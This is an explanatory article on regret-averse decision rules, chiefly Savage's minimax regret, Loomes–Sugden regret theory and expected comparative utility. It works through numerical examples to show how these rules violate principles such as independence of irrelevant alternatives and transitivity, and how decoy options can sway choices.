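# Regret-averse decision rules and the principles of rational choice they violate

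## What regret-averse rules say and which principles are at stake

In decision theory, regret aversion is a way of choosing between options whose results are uncertain. A regret-averse person judges each option by comparing what it would yield with what the other options would have yielded in the same circumstances. Expected utility theory, by contrast, evaluates each option separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, an option's value is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities, and a rational person chooses an option with the highest value.

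Regret-averse rules violate several principles that decision theorists have often treated as requirements of rationality. Under these principles, adding an option that nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others, preferences should not be circular, and people should prefer better odds of better outcomes. When a rule and a principle conflict, one of them must be rejected, and decision theorists disagree about which.

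### States, acts and regret

Someone leaving the house doesn't know whether it will rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. In terms that decision theorists largely owe to the statistician Leonard Savage, rain and dry weather are states, or ways the world might be. Taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state, so leaving the umbrella at home gives a soaking if it rains and free hands if it doesn't. The menu is the set of available acts. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person choosing, on a scale where the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary.

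Suppose the utilities are these:

| Act | Utility, rain | Utility, dry | Regret, rain | Regret, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The regret of an act in a state is how much less utility it yields than an available alternative, usually the best one, would yield in the same state. If it rains, the person without an umbrella gets 0 and could have had 6, so leaving the umbrella behind has a regret of 6. If it stays dry, carrying the umbrella has a regret of 3.

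Regret is defined without reference to emotion, and an act can have a large regret even if nobody ever learns how the alternative would have turned out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage preferred the word "loss" because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion" and worried that readers would think the person choosing must eventually find out what the other act would have brought.

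### The worst case: minimax regret

Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Then, with the maximum running over every act b on the menu,

regret(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s).

Minimax regret is Savage's rule of choosing the act whose maximum regret across all states is smallest. Taking the umbrella has a maximum regret of 3 and leaving it has a maximum regret of 6, so someone following the rule takes the umbrella. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so they take it however unlikely rain is, as long as rain is possible.

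Savage admitted that this can look odd. He imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under his version of the rule, which allows people to mix acts at random, they should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, though he expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was clearly sound. (In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella with probability two thirds would reduce the largest average regret from 3 to 2.) He thought the rule could not be defended in general, but he could accept it where even the largest regret was small and his own probabilities were too vague to act on.

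Savage used the example of a ladder that may be defective to show why a cautious person might measure shortfalls rather than simply guard against the lowest utility. Throwing the ladder away and buying another has a utility of −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it has a utility of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. A person who guards only against the lowest utility throws the ladder away, however strongly tests suggest that it is sound. Suppose that a free test is wrong one time in ten. If the ladder is defective, following the test yields −1.9 on average, which is worse than −1, so this person ignores the test. The regret from following the test averages 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound, while throwing the ladder away untested has a regret of 2 if it is sound. Minimax regret can therefore take account of evidence that the worst-case rule ignores, which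 is the best reason for preferring it to that rule.

### Regret theory, and when regret makes no difference

Regret theory brings the probabilities back. With p(s) for the probability of state s, a follower of the theory prefers act A to act B when

Σ p(s) · Q(u(A, s) − u(B, s)) > 0,

where the sum runs over all the states. Q is an increasing function that fixes how much a utility difference within a state counts. It satisfies Q(−x) = −Q(x), so an advantage of a given size in one state exactly cancels a shortfall of that size in an equally probable state. The formula compares two acts and no more. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended it to larger menus, because pairwise preferences that run in a circle leave open what a person should choose from the whole set.

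One might expect any concern for regret to pull a person away from expected utility. It need not. Let regret count in proportion to its size, let best(s) be the highest utility available in state s, and let the probabilities be the same whichever act the person chooses. Then

expected regret of a = Σ p(s) · [best(s) − u(a, s)]
= Σ p(s) · best(s) − expected utility of a.

The sum containing best(s) is the same for every act on the menu, so the act with the least expected regret is the act with the greatest expected utility. With a 30 per cent chance of rain, that sum is 8.8. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 6.7 and an expected regret of 2.1, and leaving it has 7.0 and 1.8. Robert (2023), in *Expected comparative utility theory*, notes that the same is true of what he calls the basic regret-based theory. The argument assumes that the choice of act does not affect the probabilities.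 If carrying an umbrella made rain likelier, the sum would differ from act to act and would no longer cancel when the acts are compared.

A regret-averse rule therefore differs from expected utility only if it also makes one of three changes. It can replace the average with a worst-case test, as minimax regret does, it can make Q nonlinear, or it can measure the shortfall from a different benchmark.

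### Two meanings of regret aversion

A nonlinear Q can push a person in either direction, and writers have used the same name for both. In the umbrella case, taking the umbrella is better by 6 if it rains and worse by 3 if it does not. How likely must rain be before the person takes it?

| How a utility difference counts | Take the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds |
|---|---|
| In proportion to its size (expected utility) | 33% |
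| By its square | 20% |
| By its square root | 41% |
| By its direction alone | 50% |

Squaring the differences (and keeping their signs) gives aversion to large regrets. Q is then convex for gains, meaning that it gets steeper as the gain grows, so one big shortfall outweighs several small ones that add up to the same amount. For example, 6 squared is 36, while 3 squared plus 3 squared is only 18. The regret of a soaking therefore counts most, and the person takes the umbrella at a fairly low chance of rain. Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, call this assumption "regret averse" when it is stated for sums of money. They report that regret theorists often make it, but doubt how widely it applies. The difference between 8 and 0 may feel larger than the differences between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 combined, if a difference of 4 is too small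 to bother anyone. That explanation fails for 8,000, 4,000 and 0, because nobody ignores a difference of 4,000.

The last row of the table shows the simplest form of aversion to likely regrets, in which the person prefers whichever act is more likely to do better, however small the margin. This is a limiting case of regret theory, in which Q is flat except for a jump at zero. Using the square root for Q is a milder move in the same direction. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses "regret aversion" in roughly this sense. *Regret Aversion* (Wilkinson 2024) describes it as wanting the option one picks to do better than the rejected ones would have done, possibly by a wide margin. An abstract for the AAP 2026 philosophy conference mentions probability explicitly, describing an agent who wants the chosen option to be more likely to turn out better. Wilkinson defends such preferences partly because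 they give weight to what is objectively best.

Both attitudes differ from risk aversion, which concerns the spread of an act's own possible outcomes. A risk-averse person can evaluate taking the umbrella without considering what would have happened without it. The two attitudes also differ enough from each other that an argument for one may be an argument against the other. At a 40 per cent chance of rain, a person averse to large regrets and a person who maximises expected utility both take the umbrella, but a person who follows the more-likely-to-do-better rule leaves it at home.

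### A different benchmark

Robert keeps the averaging and the proportional regret but compares each act with the best of the *other* acts. An act that is best in some state is then credited with its margin over the runner-up, whereas its ordinary regret would be zero. Because the benchmark now differs from act to act, it no longer cancels when acts are compared.

Robert illustrates the rule with a walk that has an even chance of sun or rain and five ways of dressing for it, from a poncho with rain boots to running shoes with no protection. Their utilities in sun and in rain are (2, 10), (4, 8), (6, 6), (8, 4) and (10, 2), so each has an expected utility of 6. Under Robert's rule, the poncho scores −8 in sun and +2 in rain, an average of −3, and the running shoes also average −3. The three compromises average −4, so the rule permits only the two extremes. The extremes still score higher when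 Robert improves one compromise from (4, 8) to (5, 8), which gives it the highest expected utility of the five. Robert grants that ruling out the middle ground may seem counterintuitive, and rests the case for the rule on conceptual arguments. With only two acts and finitely many states and utilities, the rule agrees with expected utility.

### Where the rules came from

Minimax regret grew out of the work of Abraham Wald, a statistician who proposed guarding against the lowest utility. Savage published the version that uses regret in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he wrote that he seemed to be the only person who doubted that this version was his. He had thought it was Wald's until Wald expressly disowned it, because the two versions coincide in the problems Wald regarded as typical. Savage later lost faith in such methods, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax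 rules among ill-founded devices.

Three versions of regret theory appeared in 1982: David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Peter Fishburn's paper on nontransitive measurable utility, and "Regret Theory" by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in the *Economic Journal*. According to Sugden (2015), in *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, the three theories were very similar and were developed independently. He and Loomes learned of the other two only when their own paper was nearly done.

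Sugden traced their line of thought to a tea break at the University of Newcastle. Loomes asked him why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality, since Sugden worked on social choice theory and ought to know. Sugden replied that he thought there was no real justification for it, because Savage's minimax regret was internally consistent and could still lead to cycles in pairwise choices. By his own account, he then thought no more about the conversation. The theory took shape when Loomes read about the experiments of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and sketched how regret could explain many of their results. Loomes and Sugden began writing in April 1981 and sent off a finished paper by June.

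### The principles and the reasons for them

Loomes's question applies to every principle that regret-averse rules threaten.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that a person who chooses an act from a menu still choose it when unchosen acts are removed. The rationale is that removing an unchosen act does not change what the remaining acts yield. Savage, relaying an objection by the statistician Herman Chernoff, imagined a customer who violates the principle by switching from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese.

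*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Savage defended it by introspection. When he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, he felt much the same discomfort as when he noticed that his beliefs contradicted one another, and when he compared the three preferences, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. He admitted that he could not really refute someone who preferred to follow taste. Bikhchandani and Segal call the requirement almost obvious but note that majority voting can violate it.

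Two of the principles concern dominance. *Statewise dominance* requires people to prefer an act that is at least as good as the alternative in every state and better in some possible state, because such an act cannot turn out worse. Philosophers trust this principle enough to use it against expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a coin-tossing gamble whose expected value does not exist, and a second gamble that is identical except that every payoff is a dollar higher. The second seems plainly better, but comparing expected utilities cannot show this. *Stochastic dominance* ignores which state produces which outcome. It requires people to prefer an act that gives at least as high a probability of reaching every outcome level, and a higher probability for some, because such an act offers better odds of doing well. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays 10 on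 heads, another pays 11 on tails, and both pay nothing otherwise. The bet on tails stochastically dominates the bet on heads, although it does worse if the coin lands heads.

*Equivalence* is the principle that two acts with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, regardless of which states produce the outcomes. If both bets on the coin paid 10, a person should be indifferent between them, since the side it lands on matters only because it determines the payout.

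The *sure-thing principle* requires that a preference between two acts not depend on the outcome they share in a given state, because the choice makes no difference there. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he concludes that he should buy now.

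The *independence axiom* is a related principle about lotteries, which specify probabilities of outcomes without mentioning states. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The reason is that the third lottery is equally likely to come up, and offers the same prizes, whichever of the two a person picks.

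The independence axiom is a different principle from independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns components that the options share, while independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns which options are on the menu. Minimax regret can satisfy the first while violating the second. Mixing every act on a menu half and half with the same further act halves every regret, so the ranking by largest regret doesn't change. The rule therefore respects the independence axiom in that form, even though it evaluates every act against the others on its menu.

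### Three bets

A small illustration can put several of these principles to work at once. Three states are equally likely, and three bets pay the following utilities:

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each bet pays 0 in one state, 1 in another and 2 in the third. They differ only in which state brings which payoff.

### What a clash can show

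Every choice of curve for Q leads to some conflict with the principles of rational choice. Bikhchandani and Segal report that regret-based preferences are transitive only if they coincide with expected utility. But a conflict alone does not show whether the rule or the principle is at fault.

The rule may be irrational. Savage used his principles roughly as people use logic, to check his own decisions for consistency. On that view, a rule that breaks them is a mistake, however natural it feels. At the 2015 session where Sugden told the history of regret theory, the decision theorist Peter Wakker spoke of "rational theories of irrational behavior," meaning orderly models of people choosing badly. He added that Loomes and Sugden did not consider the behavior irrational.

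Alternatively, the violated principle may never have been a requirement of rational choice. Sugden took this view of transitivity because most people recognise in themselves the feelings behind regret theory, and those feelings do not seem irrational. Wilkinson leaves open whether violating these principles decisively counts against regret aversion, or whether regret aversion is a decisive objection to every normative theory of decision so far.

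The conflict may also be only apparent, because someone has described the outcomes wrongly. In Savage's example, a person can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. The person prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that there will be no water nearby. If the outcomes are owning the suit and owning the racket, the news has reversed a preference between outcomes, which Savage's theory forbids. Savage replied that the outcomes are instead things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and the preference between those never changed. Bell's paper similarly suggests that expected utility may only appear to fail because theorists have described outcomes in money alone, leaving out regret. This suggestion needs some limit on what the description of an outcome may include. Without one, a person could make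 any pattern of choices consistent by adding to the descriptions, and the principles would forbid nothing.

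## A third option that reverses the choice between the first two

A person who follows minimax regret can switch from one option to another because a third becomes available, even if they don't take the third. This illustration has two states and three acts:

| Act | Utility, state 1 | Utility, state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

While only A and B are on the menu, the best available utility is 8 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. When C joins them, the best utility in state 2 rises to 10. The regrets are as follows:

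| Act | Without C: state 1 | Without C: state 2 | Largest | With C: state 1 | With C: state 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | **4** | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| C | – | – | – | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The person chooses A when the only options are A and B, but chooses B when C is added. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because C changes the choice between A and B even though the person doesn't choose C.

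Adding C reverses the choice because it raises A's regret in state 2 from 4 to 10, which increases A's maximum regret. B's regret in state 2 also rises by 6, from 0 to 6, but B already had a regret of 6 in state 1, so its maximum doesn't change. B is better than A by 4 in state 2 whether or not C is available. The order of A and B changes only because the rule depends only on maximum regrets. If the person averaged regrets instead, both averages would rise by 6 times the probability of state 2, and A and B would keep their order.

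As C's payoff in state 2 increases, the person's choice changes from A to B and then to C. They stay with A if the payoff is below 6, choose B if it is between 6 and 12, and choose C if it is above 12.

The added option can also make people bolder. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one or ten, and the client will tolerate only one. Pressing on yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, going back yields 0 either way, and checking before deciding yields 5,001 or −4,999. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999. Halpern and Leung then add an option with twice the stakes of pressing on, yielding 20,000 or −20,000. The rule doesn't recommend this option, because its maximum regret is 20,000. But adding it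 raises the maximum regret of checking to 14,999 and leaves that of pressing on at 10,000, so the rule now recommends pressing on without checking.

### Whether tossing a coin helps

B is a strange choice from the full menu of A, B and C. Tossing a fair coin between A and C yields 4 on average in state 1 and 5 in state 2, which beats B in both. An expected utility maximiser would not choose B whatever the probabilities, because B beats A only if the chance of state 1 is below 40 per cent and beats C only if that chance is above 75 per cent. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a similar case with three scenarios, in which no probabilities support the minimax regret choice.

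The reversal does not depend on this flaw. Suppose C is replaced with a reckless act D, which yields −100 in state 1 and 8 in state 2. The largest regrets are then 8 for A, 6 for B and 108 for D, so the person again switches from A to B. This time B is a sensible choice for some probabilities of the two states. If the chance of state 1 is 20 per cent, for example, B has the highest expected utility of the three.

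Randomising doesn't remove the effect of D either. Under Savage's randomised version of the rule, a person with only A and B should choose A with probability 60 per cent, which brings the average regret in each state down to 2.4. Adding D to the menu lowers the probability of choosing A to 20 per cent, even though the rule gives D itself a probability of zero.

### Which added acts can matter

Under minimax regret, adding a statewise dominated act never causes a switch. Suppose V is already on the menu and W is a new act, with

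u(V, s) ≥ u(W, s) in every state s.

V yields at least as much as W in every state, so adding W does not change the best available utility in any state. Each old act therefore keeps the same regret in every state and the same maximum regret. W's regret is at least as large as V's in every state, so W cannot have a smaller maximum regret than V. W can at most tie with the acts the person would have chosen anyway.

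The proof doesn't need a single act that beats W everywhere. It is enough that in each state *some* act on the menu does at least as well as W, and these can be different acts in different states. An added act can therefore disturb the choice among the others only if it is strictly the best act in at least one state, as C and D are in state 2. (Not every regret-based rule has this protection, and a dominated option can sway some of them.)

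### Chernoff's objection and Milnor's axioms

The complaint behind Savage's story of the butcher's geese came from Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1954 in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions*. Manski (2008) quotes the passage in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*. Chernoff observed that a person following minimax regret may choose one of four strategies, then switch to another when a strategy they hadn't chosen becomes unavailable. He considered this very serious, because the presence of "an undesirable strategy" should not influence the choice among the others. Manski points out that this is Chernoff's whole argument. Chernoff didn't show that anyone who chooses this way ends up worse off.

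In the same year, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules for choosing without probabilities by listing the principles each one satisfies. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2007) restates the list, which includes a complete and transitive ranking of the acts on each menu, indifference to how acts and states are labeled, and preference for an act that is better in every state. The list also includes column duplication, which requires that splitting a state into two with identical payoffs leave the ranking unchanged. This excludes treating all states as equally likely, because the split would double the weight of that state's payoffs.

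Milnor's principle of row adjunction requires that adding an act never change the ranking of the old ones. Minimax regret violates this principle, although the rule of guarding against the lowest utility satisfies it. To characterise minimax regret, Milnor replaced row adjunction with a weaker principle, under which a new act leaves the ranking of the old ones unchanged if it is not uniquely best in any state. The proof above established this condition. He also added column linearity, under which adding the same amount to every act's payoff in one state leaves the ranking unchanged. Puppe and Schlag find little intuitive appeal in column linearity and, like Chernoff, use the independence axiom instead.

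The substitution makes it easier to see what minimax regret offers in return for its dependence on the menu:

| Principle | Expected utility | Worst-case utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchosen acts never matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Added acts that are not strictly best in any state never matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixing every act with the same further act leaves the ranking unchanged | Yes | No | Yes |

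The property in the last row is an advantage of minimax regret over the worst-case rule. A person who follows the worst-case rule chooses B over A, because B's minimum utility is 2 and A's is 0. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether they receive the result of their choice or the result of a fixed act that yields 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. Choosing A then yields an average of 4 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, while choosing B yields 1 and 12. The same person now chooses A, although the fixed act is equally likely to replace either choice. A person who follows minimax regret chooses A in both cases, because the largest regrets are 4 for A and 6 for B without the coin toss, and 2 for A and 3 for B with it.

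### Why caution and independence lead to the reversal

The dependence on the menu follows from combining the independence axiom with caution. A cautious person who accepts the axiom might compare options by their lowest utility whenever the best available utility is the same in every state. In those cases, maximizing the lowest utility is equivalent to minimizing the largest regret, so a person could hold this view without caring about regret.

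Suppose A and B are each mixed half and half with an act yielding 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, giving (4, 2) for A and (1, 4) for B. The best utility is now 4 in both states, and the cautious person chooses A's mixture, since its minimum is 2 and the minimum of B's mixture is 1. By the independence axiom, they must also choose A from the original menu.

Adding C to the menu changes which act equalises the best utilities. Mixing each option half and half with (2, 0) gives (5, 0) for A, (2, 2) for B and (1, 5) for C. The best utility is then 5 in both states and the minimums are 0, 2 and 1, so the cautious person chooses B. By the independence axiom, they must also choose B from the unmixed menu of A, B and C. Puppe and Schlag derive minimax regret using the same device, which they take from Chernoff.

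Someone who finds the reversal absurd must therefore give up either the caution or the independence axiom. Expected utility maximisers give up the caution. Anderson and Zachary show that users of regret have few other ways to avoid the reversal. Suppose a rule ranks at least three options by a continuous function of their regrets that never improves as a regret grows. If the rule also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must amount to minimising expected cost under some probabilities.

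The central step in their proof is that changing only a third option can raise the regrets of two others in a given state by the same amount. The ranking of those two must stay the same after every such increase, so it can depend only on the differences between their regrets. Weighted sums of regrets meet this requirement, but maximum regret does not, because an equal increase can reverse the ranking, as it did when the regrets of A and B changed from (0, 4) and (6, 0) to (0, 10) and (6, 6).

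### Describing choice menu by menu

No single ranking of all possible acts can represent someone who switches between A and B in this way. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) therefore models regret-minimising players with choice functions, which specify what a player would choose from each menu separately.

Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, and Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, showed that regret-averse choice still has an exact structure when described this way. A choice correspondence assigns to each menu M the set Ch(M) of acts that the person is willing to choose. The independence axiom then requires that, for any fixed act H and any λ between 0 and 1,

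Ch(λM + (1 − λ)H) = λCh(M) + (1 − λ)H.

The whole menu is mixed with H, so the benchmark for regret changes along with the acts. Stoye gives a set of axioms that a choice correspondence satisfies only if it follows minimax regret. According to Anderson and Zachary, there are eight axioms, two of which replace independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the first, if each act on the menu has the same outcome in every state, a new act can change the choice only if the person chooses it. The second applies the same condition to any new act that, in each state, does no better than the best existing act in that state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's framework by adding a form of the sure-thing principle for choices that depend on data.

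Hayashi's model allows judgements about how likely the states are. In one special case, the person has a set of probability distributions over the states, works out each act's expected regret under every distribution in the set, and chooses the act whose highest expected regret is smallest. This is the same as Savage's rule if the set contains every distribution, and the same as maximizing expected utility if it contains only one.

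Stoye proposes to identify ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the right probabilities, with failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a person thinks the chance of state 1 is between 30 and 50 per cent. With only A and B available, A's highest expected regret is 2.8 and B's is 3, so they choose A. With D added, the figures are 5.6 and 5, so they choose B. Now suppose the range is 45 to 50 per cent. A then has the higher expected utility, and so the lower expected regret, under every probability in the range, and no added option can put B ahead of A. Adding an option can reverse the order of two acts only if each has the higher expected utility under some probability in the range.

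The axioms show that the reversals under minimax regret are systematic rather than arbitrary, but they do less to justify the rule. Under one of them, a new act can affect the choice among the others only if it is best in some state. This condition suits a rule that compares every act with the best one in each state, but someone who does not already compare acts that way has little reason to accept it.

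### Reasons that a new option might supply

People often have good reasons to change their choice when offered a new option they don't want. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon rather than steak because he doesn't trust the kitchen. The waiter then mentions that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man dislikes both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that serves them probably knows how to cook a steak. Luce and Raiffa concluded that the principle applies only where new acts give no information about which state is true.

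This explanation does not help with A, B and C, because the example fixes the payoffs and the appearance of C gives no information about which state obtains. Even if it did, minimax regret would be a poor way to use that information, because it ignores probabilities. A hint that state 2 was more likely would give an expected utility maximiser a reason to move towards B, but it would make no difference to someone following minimax regret unless it ruled out a state altogether.

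The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described other reasonable reversals in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple if there are two. The second apple changes what it means to take one, because the guest no longer deprives anyone of the last apple. In another case, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice between tea and cocaine. The reason is again information, since the offer reveals something about the acquaintance.

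Minimax regret requires a person to switch even if they would feel no worse about getting 0 when 10 was available than when only 4 was, and even if they will never learn how the other acts would have turned out. If they would feel worse, adding C may change what choosing A amounts to, but that feeling belongs in the utilities, and the table should already include it.

A defender can still reply that C raises the biggest potential mistake in choosing A from 4 to 10, and that a person may reasonably want to limit their biggest potential mistake. That aim is coherent, but C increases the potential mistake in choosing B by just as much in the same state. The reply will therefore convince only someone who cares about the size of the biggest mistake in itself, and not only about how much better one act would be than the other.

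### Robust choice

Klaus Nehring accepts that a judgement about which act is *better* shouldn't depend on the menu, but denies that every rational choice expresses such a judgement. His *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) begins with a version of Pascal's wager involving many jealous gods. A secular life yields −10 if a god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life yields 9 if the person has chosen the right faith, −11 if the wrong one, and −1 if there is no god. The person has no idea which god exists, if any.

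With m faiths to choose from, picking one at random yields −11 + 20/m on average if a god exists. With more than 20 faiths, this is below the −10 from a secular life, so a secular life is better than a random faith whether or not there is a god. Choosing a particular faith would mean treating its god as likelier than the others, and the person has no grounds for that. Nehring concludes that the person should live a secular life. If a repressive government then bans every faith but one, the argument no longer applies, because it relied on the rival faiths being available. Minimax regret gives the same pattern. With all the faiths available, each has a largest regret of 20 and a secular life has 19. With only one available, that faith's largest regret is 1 and a secular life's is still 19, so the person should adopt the faith.

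Nehring also shows, without assuming minimax regret, that the independence axiom conflicts directly with consistency across menus. Suppose a person is completely ignorant about which of three states obtains. On one menu, they can abstain, which pays (0, 0, 0), or bet on any one of the states, winning 3 if right and losing 2 if wrong. Nothing favours one bet over another, and choosing among them at random loses a third of a unit on average in every state, so they should abstain.

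On a second menu, the person can abstain, make the same bet on state 1, or make a bolder bet that pays (5, −5, −5). Subtracting the first bet's payoffs from all three acts leaves (−3, 2, 2) for abstaining, (0, 0, 0) for the first bet and (2, −3, −3) for the bolder bet. Under the independence axiom, this subtraction cannot affect the choice. A completely ignorant person has no reason to treat "state 1" differently from "state 2 or 3", so abstaining and the bolder bet are now mirror images. An even mixture of the two loses half a unit in every state, so the person should choose the first bet. Adding the bolder bet therefore switches their choice from abstaining to the first bet.

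In Nehring's view, robustness is a property of endorsing a choice from a particular set, not of the act itself. The person considers robustness only because they have applied all their judgements about which acts are better and still not settled the choice.

This is a better defence than the appeals to information or manners, because it explains why an added option can matter without changing anyone's evidence or any outcome. But it supports dependence on the menu more than it supports minimax regret. Nehring assumes that people can always randomise, which rules out choosing B from the menu of A, B and C, because a coin toss between A and C is better in both states. The argument could therefore support at most the switch that D causes. Nehring also proposes a rule other than minimax regret, which compares how well each act does under each reasonable probability with the range of results available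 on the menu.

### The menu actually faced

Manski questions why anyone should care about consistency across menus. A farmer deciding what to plant, for example, wants as much profit as possible but doesn't know what the weather or prices will be. The farmer faces only one menu, and what they would have planted from another has no effect on their profit, so requiring the two choices to be consistent doesn't help them. Manski calls the principle that only the actual menu matters "respect for actuality". He thinks only two prescriptions deserve universal acceptance: avoid statewise dominated acts and, if probabilities are available, avoid stochastically dominated ones. In his view, minimax regret and expected utility are both reasonable ways to choose among the remaining acts, and expected utility has no special status.

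Manski also considers a stricter version of the principle, under which a person evaluates each act only by its own payoffs. Minimax regret violates this version because it compares an act's payoff in each state with the best payoff available in that state, which may come from another act. Manski doesn't regard the stricter version as a requirement.

His argument does show that Chernoff needed to say more. Two choices that would look inconsistent together harm nobody if only one of them is ever made. But the argument assumes that the actual menu is settled, and often it isn't. D is a bet that loses heavily in state 1 and pays in state 2, and anyone with access to a bookmaker can probably find one like it. If that bet counts as available, the person should choose B, and otherwise A. If ever larger bets were allowed, the best utility in state 2 would grow without limit, and Halpern and Leung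 have to assume a ceiling on each menu's utilities to keep regrets finite. In practice someone has to decide which options to list, and under minimax regret that decision can determine the choice between options that everybody would have listed.

Other people can exploit this by adding a decoy. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly cheaper than every other in some scenario, a suitably designed decoy can make it the minimax regret choice, as D does for B. The decoy must be much cheaper than that option in the same scenario, so that the regret of every other option there becomes large, and expensive enough in other scenarios that the rule doesn't select it.

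The concern is practical, because planners use the rule. Anderson and Zachary report that National Grid, in Britain, has used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which network reinforcements to start. The rule lets public bodies follow a clear procedure without assigning probabilities that a losing firm might dispute. In one of their examples, three projects have these costs, with negative numbers for savings:

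| Project | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

The planner can build any combination of projects, and the cost of a combination is the sum of its projects' costs. If only X and Y are available, the planner should build both, with a largest regret of 1. If Z is also available, the planner should build Y alone. In scenario 3, building Y and Z would save 4, while building X and Y would save only 1, so building X and Y now has a regret of 3. The firm behind X therefore loses its contract because Z is available, even though Z is not built.

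Manski could answer that Z is a real option and that a planner who ignored it would be ignoring the actual problem. That is fair if Z is a sincere offer, but the rule treats a sincere offer the same as one that a rival submitted to displace X. Screening out the insincere offers takes a judgement that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. This may not matter much to a farmer deciding alone about a field, but it is a strong reason for a public body to use another rule, because its advice has to withstand people with an interest in the result.

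### The minimax-regret voter

Political scientists had a related dispute in 1974 and 1975. Voting takes time, and a single vote almost never decides a large election, so expected utility does not easily explain why people vote to influence the result. John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina suggested that some voters might be following minimax regret.

Let the preferred candidate's victory be worth 1, a tie 0.5 and defeat 0, and suppose voting subtracts 0.1 from each. If the vote makes no difference, the regret of having voted is 0.1. If the vote would have created or broken a tie, the regret of having stayed at home is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. The person therefore votes, however unlikely a close result is. More generally, they vote whenever voting subtracts less than a quarter of the value of victory.

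Critics tried to discredit the rule by adding options or remote disasters. Gordon Tullock's reply, *The Paradox of Not Voting for Oneself*, describes a person who would love to hold the office and cannot rule out that one more write-in vote would win it. That person's largest regret may come from failing to write in their own name. Similarly, if a fatal accident on the way to the polling station is possible, the largest regret may come from having gone. These objections work against ignoring probabilities, but they don't depend on an unchosen option, because the person casts the write-in vote and the accident is a state of the world, not an option.

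Adding a different option makes the voter's choice depend on an option they reject. Suppose they could also spend the day driving neighbours to the polls, which would cost 0.6 and add ten votes for their candidate. If the candidate would otherwise lose by five votes, driving yields 0.4, staying at home yields 0 and voting alone yields −0.1. The largest regret is now 0.5 for voting alone, still 0.4 for staying at home, and 0.6 for driving, which occurs when driving makes no difference to the result. To minimise their largest regret, the person who was going to vote should now stay at home, only because driving is available.

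## A dominated option that changes the choice

Under minimax regret, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones unless it is strictly the best in some state. Expected comparative utility theory, which Robert illustrated with five ways of dressing for a walk, gives no such protection. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, gives the score of an act, measured against the best of the *others*, as

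ECU(a) = Σ p(s) · [u(a, s) − max over b ≠ a of u(b, s)].

The acts on a menu can all have negative scores. Robert's final measure therefore takes each act's score and subtracts the highest score among the other acts, which doesn't change the ranking.

With two acts, each is the benchmark for the other, which is why the theory then agrees with expected utility. With more acts, the runner-up starts to matter. Let lead(a, s) be the amount by which act a beats the runner-up in state s, or zero if a isn't the best act there. Then

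ECU(a) = expected utility of a + Σ p(s) · lead(a, s) − Σ p(s) · best(s).

The last sum is the same for every act, so the theory ranks acts by expected utility plus average lead. A runner-up that nobody would consider taking can shrink an act's lead.

### A worse option and a twin

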